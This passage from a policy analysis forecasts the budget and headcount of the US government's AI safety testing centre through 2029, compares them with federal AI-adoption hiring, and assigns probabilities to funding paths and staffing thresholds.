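The President's request can be used to check these prices. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), it would add $16.05 million for the centre and 34 posts for AI work, or about $472,000 a post, which is 4% above the higher price. Adding 34 people to a staff of 22 to 29 gives 56 to 63, so the lower half of the range for $27 million looks more likely. Some of the posts may be elsewhere in NIST, because the request attaches them to a wider programme.

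About $5 million of the increase would pay for studying frontier models, publishing the results and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", rather than for work on catastrophic risk. If the posts were divided in the same proportions as the money, 11 of the 34 would be for work other than catastrophic risk.

The increase would also come from NIST's main research account, which would shrink by $520 million under the request, including $405 million that paid for one-off projects. Excluding those projects, the House's spending bill would cut the account by at least as much as the request. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the account at $725 million on that basis, about $119 million less than in 2026. If NIST's other laboratories lose staff, CAISSI will be able to borrow fewer people from them.

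### How IFP reached $84 million

These estimates use staff costs from the think tank IFP. IFP started with the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's June 2025 announcement gave the centre, sorted them into four groups, consulted members of evaluation organisations, and compared its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as AISI. Dividing IFP's cost for each group by $350,000 gives the number of staff for that group.

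| Work | Yearly cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 149 |

IFP then added support staff, overheads, contracts and computing power. Applying its published percentages to the $52 million gives $74 million to $79 million, which is $5 million to $10 million short of the $84 million total. The percentages also imply a total staff of about 163 to 173, so an $84 million centre would probably employ fewer than 185 people. A staff of 240 would leave nothing for computers or outside experts. On the same proportions, $100 million would pay for about 200 people.

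At most 109 of the 149 specialists would develop or run evaluations, and some of those would write standards or track foreign competitors. The rest would mostly recruit, brief and negotiate.

The smaller, $26 million centre would still run the core tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyberattack risks. It would give up hackathons, close work with the intelligence agencies and most international work. The first $16 million above today's budget would therefore probably reduce catastrophic risk more than the next $58 million.

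Some of IFP's assumptions look doubtful. For example, it allows 8% for computing power, about $5.7 million a year for the larger centre, but tests in which AI agents attack simulated networks for hours could cost much more. If computing took 30% instead, each post would cost about $539,000 and $84 million would pay for 156 people.

IFP also expects evaluators to build tests early and run them for many years before major updates, freeing staff for other work. AISI's experience suggests that tests become outdated sooner. Models overtook human experts on its biology questions in early 2024, and a test that every new model passes does little to show which one is more dangerous. A centre that had to keep replacing its tests could never free those staff.

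IFP's list of tasks isn't binding either, since IFP acknowledges that the Action Plan makes recommendations. IFP says America would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the national budget. This figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model takes about as much work in a large country as in a small one.

### From a bill to a new tester

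The House bill that offers $20 million, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would only authorise the money. Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law, and could provide less. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly the same work as now, but somewhat more of it and somewhat better.

Bills like this move slowly. The Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft that contained the $100 million, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the science committee, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends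 in early January has to start again.

The money is late too. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of the regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law was funding military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, and presumably funds CAISSI on similar terms. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the White House was by then seeking exceptions in the next stopgap for munitions, a battleship and missile defence.

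The 2028 budget is the first that the new Congress can write from the start. Agencies were drafting it in September, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), and it takes effect in October 2027. If hiring and clearances take five to nine months, most of the testers it pays for would start between March and July 2028. A large increase in the 2029 budget would barely have produced a full team by summer 2029.

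The Commerce Department could expand CAISI faster by acting without Congress. IFP says that managers can redirect roughly 70% of NIST's research account. Using the House's figure for the account, that is about $500 million, and 2% of it would double CAISI's funding. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff. Its headcount could therefore grow even if its appropriation stays flat, but so far the department has shown little sign of using these options on a large scale.

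### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat and so its likely next chair, said in June that she would have supported $100 million for the centre, FedScoop reports. A new cross-party AI safety caucus has more than two dozen House members.

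Trump can still veto what they pass. "I have total veto power," he said after the election, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle to new legal powers than to funding. Trump's own budget requested $27 million for CAISSI, whose funding is part of a much larger bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. The Senate version totals about $81 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so even $100 million would be about 0.12% of it. A president would be unlikely to veto the whole bill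 over that amount. For this reason, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests funding the centre through must-pass bills.

Bipartisan support for the package may weaken. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the package's main safety bill, and may proceed without Obernolte. Some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take jurisdiction away from their committees.

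Kratsios has backed more money for the centre. In January, however, he told a House hearing that it should concentrate on standards that help AI spread across industries, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. The centre could therefore use the money to hire more people to write guidelines but few more to test models.

### Incidents

Bullock expects long quiet periods followed by short bursts of legislation. He told Transformer there might be great interest in "suddenly beefing up CAISI" after "some scary thing happens". Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses it will take something at least as shocking to override a veto or change Trump's mind.

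Events in 2026 support only part of this. The release of Anthropic's Mythos led to an executive order within two months, but the order set aside no money for the new tests. The Hugging Face attack led to hearings, letters and bills, but by December Congress still hadn't raised the centre's funding. Incidents seem to lead to executive orders much sooner than to new government jobs. An attack that cut off ordinary people's electricity or access to their bank accounts might have a different effect.

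Government funding after a disaster may not go to testers either. Wiblin expects the public to rally behind a simple demand to ban superintelligence. Enforcing a ban would take many inspectors, but they might spend their time checking data centres and training runs, which requires different skills from testing a finished model.

### Private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would place much of the checking outside government. Saxena reports that companies training the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. The requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences.

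Supporters argue that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop this model, says the bill sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves the testing methods open. But the government would revoke a verifier's licence when its work had failed in practice, which may be too late for a catastrophic risk. Fathom wants officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Transformer notes that under the Great American AI Act as drafted, a company would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

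A count of government staff can miss people who oversee frontier developers, because some may be private auditors. Suppose five developers each had 12 private auditors, and ten officials licensed the audit firms. Oversight would gain 70 people, but the count would include only the ten officials. Analysts should report private auditors separately, since officials can't reassign them in an emergency.

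State laws could move the checking of frontier developers to private firms sooner. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier-safety laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced these with federal rules, but Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, according to Politico. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November. Where state laws require outside audits, private firms will do the checking whatever Congress gives CAISSI.

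### Would a separate agency help?

The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead. According to Transformer, they reason that Commerce is meant to promote economic growth, which can conflict with ensuring safety.

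Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. A 1954 law opened the industry to private companies and made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating it. Critics came to believe that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. Congress split the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over energy research and development.

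The separation took two decades, and a presidential commission still sharply criticised the new regulator after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. This suggests that an independent testing centre could also fall short, although it might be better placed to publish unwelcome results.

The comparison fails in two ways. The nuclear regulators had an established staff and the power to license plants, and an independent body could inherit both. A new agency formed from CAISI would inherit only a few dozen people and voluntary agreements, with no power to stop a release. The old commission also ran the government's own nuclear weapons and reactor programmes, whereas private companies build the frontier models. The Commerce Department therefore promotes AI by helping companies sell a product, and it would continue to do so after CAISI left.

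Congress has so far considered only a study of moving the centre, so the chance that the centre leaves Commerce by the summer of 2029 is probably about 10%.

### Three paths for oversight

The table gives three paths for CAISSI. The staff figures are rounded from the estimates above, and the probabilities are judgements.

| Path | Yearly budget by fiscal 2029 | Staff in summer 2029 | Probability |
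|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Under $15 million | 25 | 25% |
| Modest | $15–50 million | 60 | 45% |
| Large | Over $50 million | 200 | 30% |

The modest path is the most likely because the House limit and the President's request both fall within it, so the two parties could agree on it without conceding much. The flat path would only require Congress to repeat what it has done for three years, which stopgap laws do automatically, but it is less likely because the President, the House science committee and OpenAI have all asked for more.

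The 30% estimate for the large path is based on a 50% chance that, by early 2028, another AI incident will alarm the public at least as much as the Hugging Face attack did. The chance of a budget above $50 million might be 45% with such an incident and 15% without one, which averages to 30%. The staff figure of 200 depends on the money coming in the 2028 budget. If it came a year later, the centre might have only half as many staff by the summer of 2029.

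### Three paths for adoption

Tech Force is the only large group of American staff hired to help government adopt AI that has a usable headcount, so the forecast uses it as an indicator of the rest. If recruits stay for two years, the number employed levels off at twice the number hired each year.

| Path | Hired each year | In post in summer 2029 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 300 | 25% |
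| Middle | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| High | 1,000 | 2,000 | 25% |

On the middle path, the programme repeats its first year. On the low path, agencies choose to spend their own money on something else, or a new president lets the programme shrink in 2029. The Biden-era hiring campaign ended at the previous change of president. Terms that began in spring 2026 run out in spring 2028, so agencies that extended few of them would soon have fewer people.

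Tech Force has filled half of one of the 1,000-person cohorts that OPM planned, and the high path requires it to fill a whole one every year. Money would help, and the America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress contribute $50 million, enough for a third of each recruit's salary. That is $50,000 each for 1,000 people, which fits an average salary of $150,000. The 2,000 people on the high path would need twice the subsidy. The institute also proposes $100 million for a Pentagon reserve of technologists who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Each reservist would add at most about half an FTE.

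Defence could exceed all of this. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money was part of a package that could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Defense Daily reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress had run out of time to pass it. Nearly all of the money would go to buildings and chips. If a thousandth of it paid for specialists at $350,000 each, it would employ about 130 people, at least four times as many as CAISI's present budget supports.

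Pressure to save money will probably help adoption more than oversight, because a department can count the hours a tool saves but not the attacks a test prevented. More adoption needn't mean more staff, though, because a department can buy a finished product, and engineers who use AI to write code may need fewer colleagues. That is one reason to expect the number of AI projects to grow faster than the number of people who build them.

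### Combining the two sides

CAISI has 25 people and Tech Force has 500, so oversight makes up about 5% of their combined staff. The next table shows that share in the summer of 2029 for each combination of the two sides' paths, along with its probability. The probabilities assume that the paths are independent.

| | Flat oversight (25) | Modest oversight (60) | Large oversight (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
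| Low adoption (300) | 8% share; 6% likely | 17% share; 11% likely | 40% share; 8% likely |
| Middle adoption (1,000) | 2% share; 12% likely | 6% share; 23% likely | 17% share; 15% likely |
| High adoption (2,000) | 1% share; 6% likely | 3% share; 11% likely | 9% share; 8% likely |

Together, these give a 75% chance that CAISSI has clearly more staff than now, but only a 48% chance that oversight's share has clearly risen. The most likely single outcome, at about 23%, is that both sides roughly double and the share barely changes.

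In some combinations the share and the number move in opposite directions. With modest oversight and high adoption, CAISSI more than doubles its staff while its share falls from 5% to 3%. With flat oversight and low adoption, the share rises to 8% although the government gains no testers. The share would rise to about 6% even if CAISSI shrank to 20 people.

Demand for oversight and adoption specialists may be linked. The June order called for more Tech Force cybersecurity recruits and new tests of models, so another incident could raise demand for both. But a Democratic Congress plans to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and it could slow some adoption projects while giving CAISSI more money.

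The share also depends on the adoption staff nobody has counted. Suppose the rest of the federal government has 2,000 of them, and that number doesn't change. Oversight's present share would then be 1%, and with modest oversight and high adoption it would rise to 1.5% instead of falling. Oversight's share falls only if the number of adoption staff grows by a larger percentage than the number of oversight staff. An analyst can't be sure which is growing faster without a full count of adoption staff, but doesn't need that count to forecast the number of testers.

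Britain's plans could produce the same divergence. If AISI's technical staff grew in proportion to the October increase in its budget, it would rise from 100 to about 167. If the government also met its 2030 target, about 50,000 people would hold digital roles. If 1% of them worked mainly on adopting AI, adoption staff would grow from 260 to 500. Oversight's share of the combined staff would then fall from 28% to 25%, even though it gained 67 people.

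### Whether the share or the number matters more

For catastrophic risk, the number of testers matters more than their share of government AI specialists, because the work of testing a model doesn't grow when a ministry hires engineers to automate letter sorting. If CAISSI needs four virologists to judge whether a model helps someone make a weapon, it needs four whether Tech Force has 300 people or 2,000.

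It is better to compare the number of testers with the number of models they have to test. CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations averaged about 16 a year, or about 1.6 staff-years each with 25 staff. If the annual number of evaluations tripled by 2029 and the staff more than doubled to 60, each evaluation would get 1.25 staff-years, about a fifth less. Evaluations that involve AI agents and long simulated attacks may also need more time than older ones.

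The share does matter for other reasons. A very low share makes oversight easier to cut, because 60 testers in one small centre would have few senior officials to defend their budget, while two thousand engineers spread across every large agency would have many. As agencies give AI agents access to payroll, benefits and defence systems, they also need more assurance staff to check those systems, and the number of assurance staff should be compared with the number working on adoption.

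A staffing threshold may be more useful than either measure. IFP thinks its limited centre, with 57 to 74 people, is the smallest that could run basic evaluations and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. CAISI would reach that size on the large path and in roughly two-thirds of cases on the modest path, so its chance of getting there by the summer of 2029 is about 60%. On a budget of $20 million, it would probably fall just short.
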